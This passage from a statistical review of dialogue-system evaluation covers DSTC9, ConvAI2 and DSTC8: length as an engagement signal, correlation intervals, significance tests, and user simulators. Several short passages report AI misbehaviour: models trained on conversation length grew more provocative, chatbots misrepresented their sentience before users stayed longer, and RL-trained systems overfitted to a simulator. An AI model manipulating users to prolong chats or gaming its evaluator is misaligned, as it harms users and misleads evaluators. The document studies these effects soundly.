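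Fang and colleagues compared conversations of similar length (36 to 50 turns) that had received either the top rating or one of the two lowest. Users were engaged in 62.5 per cent of the topics in the top-rated conversations and 28.6 per cent in the others. Walker and colleagues print extracts from two conversations that each lasted 41 exchanges. One person chatted happily about comic books and gave a 5, while the other answered questions about films with "no" and "i don't care" and gave a 1. Both were undergraduates at the researchers' university, not members of the public, which may be why the second stayed so long.

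People who have a task to complete, or who are paid, have other reasons to continue. Gunasekara and colleagues describe DSTC9's track for task-oriented systems, which included an automatic test where a user simulator tried to make travel bookings. For the weakest of the ten teams, successful conversations averaged 11.0 turns and all conversations 25.9, which implies about 30 turns for the failures. The simulator kept going because it could not get bored. When paid workers tested the systems, length did not distinguish one of the two joint winners, which averaged 18.5 turns, from the last-placed system, which averaged 18.8, although their success rates were 74.8 and 19.5 per cent.

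Later research on user satisfaction also suggests that length is too simple a measure. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports that satisfaction fell most when users kept their requests consistent but the model's replies became less and less relevant, and was highest when a conversation began badly and then became very stable. Two conversations of the same length could follow either pattern. Average length is still used as a sign of engagement, as in *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* (2024), which compares chatbots that use images and audio.

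### Systems built to prolong the conversation

Human ratings decided the DSTC9 ranking, so teams had little reason to lengthen conversations artificially. The 0.94 correlation might not hold in a competition that rewarded length, because teams could prolong conversations by asking constant questions or making it awkward to leave.

The Alexa Prize did reward length. To win its grand prize, a chatbot had to hold conversations of at least 20 minutes and get an average rating of 4.0. The rating requirement gave teams a reason not to keep annoyed users talking. *Athena 2.0* (2021) describes a chatbot that chose topics using a score based on both length and ratings, and reports that both increased.

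Using length as a training signal can have worse effects. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several signals taken from users' behaviour without asking for ratings. Provocative messages can prolong a conversation, and models trained on signals based on conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages than the baseline. Models trained on users' sentiment or reactions tended to produce fewer than the baseline.

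Recent chat logs include more serious cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. It was more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The study can't show that these messages caused people to stay, and its participants are not typical users. But ranking chatbots by length alone would give the highest scores to conversations like these.

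## How much a correlation across a few systems can show

In the interactive half of DSTC9, the correlation with human scores was 0.49 for FED and 0.94 for the number of turns. Each correlation comes from only 11 pairs of averages, so one misplaced system can change it substantially.

### The system that FED misjudged

The table works through the calculation for FED. Human raters tied systems 7 and 8, so both get a rank of 7.5.

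| System | Human rank | FED rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 64 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 112.5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 112.5)/(11 × 120) = 0.49

System 10 contributes 64 of the 112.5 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without it, the ranks of the other ten systems would give a sum of 40.5 and a correlation of 0.75. There is no good reason to leave it out, since organisers need to know when a metric gives a high score to a poor system. But the published correlation depends heavily on whether one team took part.

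The correlation also varies when the metric and the systems stay the same. Li and colleagues ran FED again on 2,200 of the conversations and got 0.56. In their run, system 2 scored 4.818 and system 10 scored 4.799, which reversed their order, so FED correctly picked the top two systems. Yeh and colleagues got 0.39 on the same set of conversations.

### Intervals around the DSTC9 correlations

A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. The standard method is Fisher's transformation, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, compare with several alternatives. It first stretches the correlation r onto a scale where its error is roughly normal:

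z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The 95 per cent limits on that scale are

z ± 1.96c/√(n − 3)

where n is the number of systems. Applying the reverse transformation, tanh, turns the limits back into correlations. The constant c is 1 for Pearson correlation and √(1 + r²/2) for Spearman, which is less precise. For FED, z is 0.536. With c = 1 the margin is 1.96/√8 = 0.693, so the limits are −0.157 and 1.229, or −0.16 and 0.84 as correlations.

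| Predictor of the human ranking | Systems | Correlation | Interval with c = 1 | Interval with the Spearman constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 11 | 0.94 | 0.78 to 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| FED | 11 | 0.49 | −0.16 to 0.84 | −0.19 to 0.85 |
| USR | 33 | 0.35 | 0.01 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| METEOR | 33 | 0.23 | −0.12 to 0.53 | −0.13 to 0.53 |
| BERTScore | 33 | 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.52 | −0.14 to 0.53 |

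FED could be anywhere from worthless to very good at ranking systems like these. USR's result is only just significant at the 5 per cent level. Only the number of turns clearly has a strong correlation with the human ranking.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they treat the systems as independent draws from a larger population, which they were not. Baidu and WeChat together supplied at least five of the 33 static entries, and two versions of one team's system provide less information than two unrelated systems.

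Deutsch and colleagues question Fisher's method for a different reason. Using metrics for summaries, they split the systems and documents in each of three datasets into halves, computed a 95 per cent interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation from the other. Fisher intervals contained it in 72, 87 and 85 per cent of trials. Intervals from a bootstrap that resamples both systems and documents contained it in 82 to 98 per cent. The researchers recommend the bootstrap because its results were closer to 95 per cent.

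In this test, a correct 95 per cent interval from one half should contain the other half's correlation only about 83 per cent of the time. Both correlations have sampling error, so the gap between them varies √2 times as much as either one. By that standard, Fisher's method did quite well and the bootstrap intervals were, if anything, too wide.

By the same reasoning, if someone repeated DSTC9 with 11 new systems, FED's correlation could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.42 to 0.91.

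Summarisation has the same problem. Using a set of 16 systems, Deutsch and colleagues estimated that the system-level Kendall correlation of ROUGE-2, a common word-overlap metric, is between −0.09 and 0.84. Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of systems the metric puts in the right order, so this interval means that ROUGE-2 gets between 9 and 54 per cent of pairs wrong.

### Testing whether one metric is better

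Mehri and colleagues conclude that USR correlates better with human scores than METEOR or BERTScore does. Only USR's correlation was significant, but that doesn't show that the difference between the metrics is significant. A correlation of 0.35 can be just above the significance threshold and one of 0.23 just below it even when the gap between them is due to chance.

Checking whether two intervals overlap doesn't test it either. Both metrics score the same systems, and both correlations use the same human ratings. If the human ratings happen to be unusually noisy, both correlations fall together, and this shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose two correlations each have a standard error of 0.18 on Fisher's scale and their errors correlate at 0.8. The standard error of the difference is

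0.18 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.11

If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.25, so a difference of 0.25 on that scale would be about one standard error. With the shared error removed, the same difference is more than two standard errors. The two separate intervals would overlap heavily in either case.

Researchers still use overlapping intervals as a shortcut for comparing results. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares an audio language model's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with one another. The intervals overlap on seven of eight qualities, and the researchers treat this as parity. For the handling of accents and dialects, the interval is −0.01 to 0.29 among the raters and −0.12 to 0.17 for the model. Both include zero, so the raters may not have agreed with one another at all,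 and matching their level of agreement would not show that the model is reliable.

A paired bootstrap tests the difference directly. For USR and METEOR it would work like this:

1. Draw 33 entries at random from the 33, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute both metrics' correlations with the human scores on that same draw.
3. Record the difference between them.
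4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

If that range excludes zero, the data favour one metric. With scores for individual replies, organisers could also redraw the openings each time, to account for chance in the choice of openings. The method is crude for small tracks, because a draw of 11 with replacement from the 11 interactive systems contains only about seven different systems on average.

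Williams' test is quicker because it needs only the number of systems and three correlations: one between each metric and the human scores, and one between the two metrics. The published DSTC9 averages are enough for a rough version of the test.

| Comparison | Correlations with human scores | Correlation with each other | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns and FED | 0.94 and 0.49 | 0.49 | about 0.01 |
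| USR and METEOR | 0.35 and 0.23 | 0.79 | about 0.3 |

The number of turns was a significantly better predictor than FED, even though their intervals overlap. USR and METEOR ranked the entries similarly, and the data give no good reason to prefer USR.

However, Williams' test could easily have missed a real difference. It assumes normally distributed scores, and it has little power when correlations are modest, as Deutsch and colleagues found. They compared ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, with a deliberately worse version that used only a random share of each summary's words. At system level, neither Williams' test nor the paired bootstrap detected the difference. In translation data with correlations averaging 0.9, 81 of 231 pairs of metrics differed significantly under Williams' test. When the researchers shifted the average to 0.6, 3 pairs did.

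They recommend a permutation test instead. It puts both metrics on a common scale, randomly swaps their scores for individual summaries, and recomputes the difference between the correlations. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger difference than the observed one. This test had the most power in their simulation, but it needs scores for individual summaries, not just averages.

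### How many systems would be enough

Fisher's formula can be turned around to find how many systems a track needs. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level, the number is roughly

n = 3 + (2.8c/z)²

with z and c computed from the true correlation.

| True Spearman correlation | Systems needed |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 33 |
| 0.35 | 66 |
| 0.23 | 150 |

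With 11 systems, a metric whose true correlation with human scores is 0.5 has only about a 30 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant correlation. FED's p-value of 0.13 is therefore weak evidence against the metric.

Measuring a correlation precisely takes more systems than showing that it isn't zero. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.2 takes around 60 systems, and to within 0.1 takes around 240. Distinguishing a metric with a true correlation of 0.50 from one with 0.35 would take more than 100 systems, even if the two metrics' scores correlate at 0.8 with each other.

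No dialogue track comes near these numbers, and neither do the much larger translation competitions. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a shared task for metrics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) used data from two years of it, with 12 to 15 translation systems per language pair in 2023 and 21 to 26 in 2024. WMT does have the advantage of repeating the comparison across languages. The 2025 task covered 16 language pairs with around 20 systems each (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). If a metric does well on most of the 16, a single unusual system is unlikely to be the reason.

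Collecting more conversations from the same 11 chatbots makes each chatbot's average score more accurate but doesn't add systems. Organisers could add older or deliberately weakened chatbots, but that changes what the correlation measures, because bad systems are easy to spot.

### Noisy ratings and similar systems

A metric can look worse than it is because the human scores contain errors. The standard correction for this, known as attenuation, is

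observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of metric scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. Suppose a metric's true correlation with quality is 0.60. The metric always gives the same conversation the same score, so its reliability is 1. If half the variation in the human ratings is noise, their reliability is 0.5, and the observed correlation will be about 0.60 × √0.5 = 0.42. With the same ratings, a metric that correlated perfectly with quality would have an observed correlation of about 0.71.

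We can't calculate reliability from DSTC9's published rater agreement, because it isn't known whether each rating was included in the mean it was compared with. But we can roughly estimate system-level reliability from the spread of the systems' scores. The table again assumes that single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and that two ratings of the same item have a correlation between 0 and 0.5.

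| | Interactive half | Static half |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the systems' human scores | 0.031 | 0.0081 |
| Part due to noise | 0.0017 to 0.0033 | 0.0033 to 0.0067 |
| Reliability | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| Highest correlation a perfect metric could expect | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.77 |

Correcting for noisy ratings would raise FED's correlation only from 0.49 to about 0.52, so noise explains little of its shortfall. The correction could matter much more for USR, whose correlation of 0.35 would rise to 0.46 with the higher reliability and to 0.83 with the lower. The lower reliability is probably an underestimate, because every static entry answered the same 100 openings and hard openings lowered all the scores alike. The correction also widens the interval. With the higher reliability, USR's interval of 0.01 to 0.62 becomes 0.01 to 0.81, so the corrected correlation is no more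 certain than the original.

The noise matters so much in the static half because the systems were so similar. A narrow range of quality lowers a correlation even when the ratings are perfect. If r is the correlation across a wide range and the narrow group has u times the spread in quality, the correlation in the narrow group is

ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided that the relation is a straight line and the metric's errors are equally large throughout. A correlation of 0.80 would fall to 0.55 if the spread halved. The metric would be making errors of the same size, but there would be less difference in quality for it to detect.

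Something similar seems to explain why simple metrics do well on old data. METEOR's turn-level correlation was 0.39 on Topical-Chat replies but only 0.01 on a set based on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Yeh and colleagues point out that stronger models wrote the second set of replies. Word matching can detect a reply full of irrelevant words, but not a sensible reply that is slightly worse than another.

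Deutsch and colleagues suspect the same effect in summarisation. Two sets of ratings covered summaries of the same news data, but one gave higher correlations and narrower intervals. The creators of that set had picked summaries from across the range of metric scores, while the other set was a random sample. The mix of good and bad summaries was probably easier to score and less typical of real use.

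One very bad system can have a similar effect on its own, particularly on Pearson correlation. Yeh and colleagues report a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.63 for METEOR on the DSTC6 Twitter replies, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.08. For BERTScore the figures are 0.67 and 0.27. People rated one system's replies well below all the others, which may account for most of the gap between the Pearson and Spearman figures.

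The range of systems a correlation should cover depends on what the metric is for. A group that wants to catch broken systems can use a correlation that includes them, but a group choosing between two good designs needs the correlation among good systems. For USR, that was only about 0.04 among the 27 static entries that people rated highest.

### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

Most metrics are introduced in papers that test them on data their creators chose. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 of them on the same 10 datasets, using the original trained models where available. Two of the three researchers had also created USR and FED. Only 13 of the metrics were run on DSTC9's interactive conversations, because the rest need a reference or, in a few cases, were left out.

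The table gives Spearman correlations for eight of the metrics. The last column covers the conversations from the FED study. Among the metrics not described earlier, USL-H checks whether a reply is grammatical, fitting and likely, and PredictiveEngage estimates how engaging it is. DEB is a version of BERT trained to reject irrelevant replies that people wrote to be misleading, and GRADE tracks how topics change from one message to the next.

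| Metric | DSTC9, single conversations | DSTC9, systems | FED study, single conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowScore | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| DEB | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| FED | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| PredictiveEngage | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| USL-H | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| DynaEval | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| USR | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| GRADE | −0.07 | −0.48 | −0.07 |

For single DSTC9 conversations, no metric's Pearson or Spearman correlation with human scores exceeded 0.15. With 2,200 conversations, a correlation of 0.14 is certainly distinguishable from zero, but it is about as weak as the link between length and ratings in single Alexa Prize conversations.

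FlowScore's correlation of 0.14 is also lower than one could get by ignoring what was said and giving each conversation its system's average human score. Those averages have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Under the assumptions above, ratings of single conversations, averaged over three raters, have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation between the two would be the ratio of their standard deviations, roughly 0.2 to 0.3. FlowScore's 0.14 could therefore come entirely from telling the chatbots apart, without any ability to tell a chatbot's good conversations from its bad ones.

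### Eleven systems or twenty?

Yeh and colleagues say their DSTC9 data covers 20 systems and their DSTC6 data covers 11, but they seem to have swapped the two numbers. DSTC9 has 2,200 conversations, 200 for each of 11 chatbots. Hori and Hori's DSTC6 track had 20 sets of replies, 19 submitted and one from a baseline, each for the same 2,000 test dialogues. That matches the 40,000 rated replies in Yeh and colleagues' data.

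A Pearson correlation must reach about 0.60 to be significant with 11 systems, but only about 0.44 with 20. The reported significance marks fit these thresholds. On DSTC9, a correlation of 0.604 is marked as significant and one of 0.566 is not. On DSTC6, a correlation of 0.487 is marked as significant, which it would not be with 11 systems.

The Spearman values show that the DSTC9 system-level correlations were computed over 11 systems. When there are no ties, the squared rank differences add up to an even number, k. With 11 systems, the correlation is 1 − k/220, so it can change only in steps of about 0.009. For example, FED's 0.391 is 1 − 134/220, and GRADE's −0.482 is 1 − 326/220. All 13 system-level values for DSTC9 fit this pattern, while a random three-decimal number would fit about one time in nine.

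Counting 20 systems instead of 11 makes FlowScore's result look more certain than it is. A Spearman correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.97 with 20 systems, but 0.57 to 0.98 with 11.

Yeh and colleagues also conclude that system-level correlations are generally very strong, but several of their datasets contain even fewer systems. Two of the datasets have only two systems each, so every system-level correlation on them is exactly 1 or −1, as they acknowledge. METEOR's correlation of 0.90 on Topical-Chat comes from ranking five systems with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. A random ranking would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, so about one of the 23 metrics tested would be expected to do so by chance. On DSTC6, which has 20 systems, very few metrics had a significant Spearman correlation at system level.

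### How far to trust FlowScore

FlowScore's correlation of 0.90 on DSTC9 is too high to be just the luckiest of 13 tries. If the metric had no relation to quality, the chance of such a result would be below one in a thousand. The result also doesn't depend on the two worst chatbots, since the correlation among the other nine is still about 0.82. The largest ranking error was placing system 2 fifth. Li and colleagues also ran FlowScore on the same 200 conversations between people as FED, and these scored 1.333, better than any chatbot. A good metric should score human conversations better than chatbot ones, but nobody rated these conversations, and the researchers assumed that people would give them 5 out of 5.

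But DSTC9 was also the only set of human-rated conversations Li and colleagues tested the metric on. They give no sign that they set any of it aside while designing the formula, for instance when they decided to include the length ratio. Yeh and colleagues got 0.90 on the same conversations, which confirms that the calculation can be repeated but not that the metric works on other chatbots.

On the FED study's conversations, FlowScore's correlation with human scores was zero. But with only 124 conversations, the confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.17, so a true correlation of 0.14 is still possible. The study also had only two chatbots, too few to test how well a metric ranks systems. FlowScore may well be good at ranking chatbots in general, but the evidence for that comes from one group of 11, and simply counting turns ranked that group slightly better.

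Other metrics also tended to do best on the datasets they were introduced with. GRADE had a correlation of 0.57 with human scores for single replies in one of its own datasets, but ranked the DSTC9 chatbots in nearly the reverse of the human order. HolisticEval, which averages scores for coherence, fluency and consistency, had a correlation of 0.76 on its own data and −0.30 on the FED study's conversations. Yeh and colleagues suggest that designers train metrics on dialogues like those in their own datasets, build them around features of those dialogues, and sometimes tune the metrics' settings on them. But DEB did better than GRADE on two of GRADE's three datasets, and USL-H did better than USR on USR's Persona-Chat data.

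Averaging all the metrics gave a correlation of 0.47 for single Topical-Chat replies and 0.53 for Persona-Chat, slightly higher than the best single metric in each case. But on GRADE's DailyDialog data, the average had a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.36 for DEB alone. Averaging helps when metrics make different mistakes, but when most of the metrics are poor, the average can be worse than a good metric alone.

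### What translation researchers do differently

Spearman correlation treats every difference in rank alike. A metric that reverses DSTC9's systems 1 and 2, which people scored 0.01 apart, pays the same penalty as one that reverses two neighbours with a clear gap between them. For ranking metrics at system level, WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which takes the uncertainty into account. For each pair of systems, it computes one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores, both for the claim that the first system is better. The metric's credit for the pair is

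1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

and its final score is the average over all pairs.

Suppose a metric slightly favours the wrong system in two pairs, with a p-value of 0.60 each time. For systems 1 and 2, the human p-value would be about 0.44, so the metric gets 0.84. For systems 2 and 10, whose human scores differ by 0.45, the human p-value is almost 0, so the metric gets only 0.40. This scoring is fairer for a track in which many entries are nearly tied, but it doesn't add evidence, because the 55 pairs at DSTC9 still come from 11 systems.

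Lavie and colleagues describe two other practices that a dialogue track could copy. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, they had two sets of human ratings, so they could treat one set as a metric and see how well it predicted the other. This gives readers a human benchmark that includes the noise in the ratings. DSTC9 had three ratings per item and could have done the same. WMT's organisers also collected their human ratings on the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. In a static dialogue track, choosing openings that draw very different replies would separate the systems better, but the scores would no longer represent ordinary openings.

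Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, ask instead how many human ratings a metric can save. They have people rate some items, run the metric on many more, and estimate the gap between two systems as

human gap on rated items + λ × (metric gap on unrated items − metric gap on rated items)

Suppose human raters score system A 0.30 higher than system B on the rated items. A's lead on the metric is 0.50 on those items but only 0.40 on the unrated ones, so the rated sample probably overstates A's lead a little. With λ = 0.5, we subtract half of that 0.10 difference from the human gap, which gives an estimate of 0.25. If the metric consistently overrates A's style, the bias is in both metric gaps and cancels when we subtract one from the other. With the best choice of λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from human ratings alone.

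When there are many more unrated items than rated ones, the share of human ratings a metric saves in comparing two systems depends on how well it predicts the difference between their human scores on each item. That share is about the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the raters', so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25 per cent of the ratings. Gao and colleagues rank metrics by averaging this share over all pairs of systems. On six WMT datasets, this gave more stable rankings than the usual system-level measures. They have tested the method only on translation, where every system handles the same texts. They also describe a version for systems tested on different inputs, as in interactive evaluation, which depends on how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings within each system.

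By this standard, even FlowScore would have been of little use at DSTC9. If its correlation within each system were as high as the 0.15 it reached across all the conversations, using it would save about 2 per cent of the human ratings, given unlimited unrated conversations. The track had only about 760 usable conversations beyond the 2,200 that people rated, which reduces the saving to roughly half a per cent.

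## Choosing winners and finalists by automatic score

People rated every final entry in DSTC9's interactive track. Organisers with more entries or less money often use automatic scores to choose which systems people will test. Bad choices then go unnoticed because people never rate the rejected entries. ConvAI2 nearly rejected its eventual winner this way.

### ConvAI2's two rankings

Twenty-three teams are on the automatic leaderboard of the 2018 competition. Dinan and colleagues computed perplexity, hits@1/20 and F1 on hidden test data and invited the top seven teams to the human round. One of them, High Five, declined. Mechanical Turk workers then chatted with each remaining system for four to six turns and rated how much they had enjoyed the chat from 1 to 4.

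| Automatic place | Team | Perplexity | hits@1/20 (%) | F1 (%) | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| 2 | ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| 4 | High Five | – | 65.9 | – | declined |
| 5 | Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| 6 | Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
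| 7 | Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| | Organisers' baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |

Hugging Face led on every automatic metric, with a perplexity just over half the next best team's. But Lost in Conversation won the human evaluation by 0.43 points, a statistically significant lead, and took the grand prize. Human partners scored 3.48. ADAPT Centre had the second-best F1 but came last in the human evaluation. The organisers' baseline, which picks ready-made replies, had a lower F1 than all but one of the entries that reported F1, yet people rated it above three of the finalists.

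A team's place in the automatic ranking depended on its best rank on any single metric. Lost in Conversation has no perplexity score on the leaderboard and came eighth on hits@1/20, so it qualified only because it was third on F1. Two other teams also had a best rank of third, so places five to seven were tied. If the organisers had invited five teams in the published order, they would have excluded Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner.

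### The fixed reply that beat every entry

F1, the metric that got Lost in Conversation into the human round, was also easy to game. Dinan and colleagues answered every message with "i am you to do and your is like", a string of frequent words from the training data. This reply scored 19.6 on the hidden test data, just above Hugging Face's 19.5.

For example, the recorded answer to the earlier question about the children's ages was "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21. You?" The fixed reply has nine words and shares three of them (I, to, you) with the 12-word answer. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 3/(9 + 12) = 0.29, while the sensible reply "All grown up, thank goodness!" gets zero.

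If a team had submitted the fixed reply, it would have come first on F1 and qualified for the human round. Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, would have dropped to fourth on F1 and missed the cut, because seven entries, including the fixed reply, would have ranked third or better on some metric. The organisers would surely have disqualified the fixed reply, since teams had to hand over their code. But a less obvious system that favoured common words could have had the same effect.

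### Why people preferred Lost in Conversation

The organisers couldn't at first explain the result, so two annotators reread a sample of both systems' conversations without knowing which system was which. They were stricter than the crowd workers, but both also gave Lost in Conversation the higher average. Dinan and colleagues discuss three weaknesses that the automatic metrics miss.

One possible explanation is repetition, which may annoy people. Systems said things like "i like watching horror" and later "i love watching scary movies", which a check for repeated words wouldn't catch. But repetition doesn't explain this result, because the winner did worse than Hugging Face on the organisers' measures of it. The winner repeated three-word sequences more than four times as often, and only 86 per cent of its responses were unique, compared with 97 per cent for Hugging Face.

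Systems also contradicted themselves. One said it was a professional runner and then that it was "not very athletic". The organisers believe such errors lowered scores, but they don't report how many each system made, so it isn't clear whether Hugging Face's made more of them.

The evidence is better for the third weakness, asking too many questions. The annotators often complained about this in Hugging Face's conversations. In 100 conversations, its system began a message with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. Dinan and colleagues rightly call their conclusion tentative. They had already looked at length, rare words and repetition before they counted questions, and with that many comparisons some difference between two systems was likely to turn up. A proper test would have people rate the same system with and without the extra questions.

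The way Hugging Face trained its system helps explain its automatic scores. According to *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019), the system learned to predict the words of the human reply and, at the same time, to tell that reply apart from a few random ones. Perplexity measures success at the first task and hits@1/20 at the second. Both tasks use conversations between two people, so the system never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier questions.

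Hidden test data stops teams from tuning to particular answers, but it can't fix a task that covers only part of holding a conversation. Hugging Face's hits@1/20 score was nearly the same on the public validation data (82.1) as on the hidden set (80.7), so the system had learned the task itself.

Systems with similar scores can also behave differently. Golovanov, Kurbanov and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Transfer Learning for Natural Language Generation*, adapted one language model to ConvAI2-style chat in two ways. The two versions had METEOR scores of 0.076 and 0.079, but one reused more words from the conversation so far, while the other drew more on the facts about its character. People might well prefer one version to the other, but it would be hard to tell which from the scores.

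### Simulated tourists at DSTC8

Task-oriented tracks should be easier to score automatically, because a booking is either right or wrong. Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) add in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* that users of these systems have a limited range of goals, so experts can program a user simulator to pursue them. The simulator can then test whole conversations at almost no cost.

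*Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes how DSTC8 used a user simulator in a track where systems acted as a tourist information desk. The simulator receives a goal, such as booking a moderately priced Japanese restaurant in the east of town. It keeps a stack of things left to say, turns the next one into a sentence with a template, and uses a language-understanding model to interpret the system's answer. A conversation succeeds if the system supplies every detail the simulator asked for and books a place that meets all the conditions. Every entry was tested on the same 500 goals.

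Mechanical Turk workers then pursued goals in their own words and judged whether they had succeeded. Each entry took part in at least 100 of these conversations. The table shows each team's best result on each test, with teams numbered by simulator rank.

| Team | Success with simulator | Success with people | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 65.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 88.6% | 65.1% | 3 |
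| 3 | 82.2% | 64.1% | 4 |
| 4 | 80.6% | 62.9% | 5 |
| 5 | 79.4% | 68.3% | 1 |
| 6 | 58.0% | 43.6% | 7 |
| 7 | 56.6% | 25.8% | 9 |
| 8 | 55.2% | 23.3% | 10 |
| 9 | 54.0% | 18.8% | 11 |
| 10 | 52.2% | 54.9% | 6 |
| 11 | 34.8% | 36.5% | 8 |

Average success fell from 66 per cent with the simulator to 48 per cent with people. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.74, which is higher than FED's at DSTC9. With only 11 teams, though, the true value could be much lower.

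The change in first place is uncertain. Team 5 beat Team 1 by 2.5 points in the human test, but with 100 conversations each, the standard error of that gap is about 6.6 points. The organisers ran extra conversations for close teams, but they would have needed nearly 3,000 per team to be confident about a lead this small. The workers' other ratings support Team 5 more strongly. It scored 4.15 out of 5 for understanding, while no other team scored above 3.78. The human test does clearly contradict Team 1's 9-point lead in the simulator's scores.

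Li, Peng and colleagues credit Team 5's success to GPT-2, which was trained on far more text than the track's data. They also suspect that the simulator is too closely tied to the existing dataset. People don't write in templates, so understanding unusual wording helps a system more with people than with the simulator.

The teams' training methods may also help explain the falls. Teams 7, 8 and 9 fell the most, by 31 to 35 points, and all three used reinforcement learning to train the part of the system that decides what to do next. This method needs many practice conversations, which the teams presumably got from the simulator. A system trained this way can learn what works with the simulator instead of how to help a tourist. However, Team 3 also used reinforcement learning and fell by only 18 points.

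The same concern applies to *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022). MultiWOZ is the collection of tourist conversations behind these tracks. The paper reports a success rate of nearly 98 per cent when both the system and the simulator were trained with reinforcement learning, and it suggests that researchers might begin to consider the task solved. This result is weak evidence for that, because the two programs had learned to cooperate with each other.

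*Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) is also too optimistic about simulation. It compared simulated and human results for five systems, and it calls simulation a valid alternative to human evaluation for developers, partly because the same system came first in both tests. But another system's success rate fell from 40.4 per cent in simulation to 14 per cent in human evaluation. A developer could have used the simulator to find the best of these five systems, but not to predict how often a system would succeed.

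The rankings also differed in a second DSTC8 task, predicting what a user would say next. Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, report that the team with the best automatic scores ranked third of four in the human evaluation. However, the automatic and human evaluations used different sets of conversations, so the metric may not be the only cause of the difference.

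### Checking the answers at DSTC9

The human percentages from DSTC8 also have a problem, because workers couldn't see the database. A system could invent a phone number and still get credit for success. The simulator similarly checked whether the system had supplied each detail, but not whether the detail was true.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9*, corrected both. The simulator now checked answers against the database. Workers who reported a success also had to copy out the details they received, which the organisers then looked up. The official human score averaged the success rates before and after this check. The organisers also doubled the simulated conversations to 1,000 per entry and collected up to 500 human ones per team.

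| Team | Simulator | People, before check | People, after check | Official human score | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 79.4% | 70.2% | 74.8% | 1, tied |
| 2 | 91.4% | 80.8% | 68.8% | 74.8% | 1, tied |
| 3 | 90.8% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 67.8% | 5 |
| 4 | 89.8% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 60.3% | 6 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 66.4% | 50.4% | 58.4% | 7 |
| 6 | 67.7% | 80.4% | 60.8% | 70.6% | 4 |
| 7 | 57.8% | 82.6% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 3 |
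| 8 | 52.6% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 9 |
| 9 | 44.4% | 67.2% | 43.2% | 55.2% | 8 |
| 10 | 21.4% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 19.5% | 10 |

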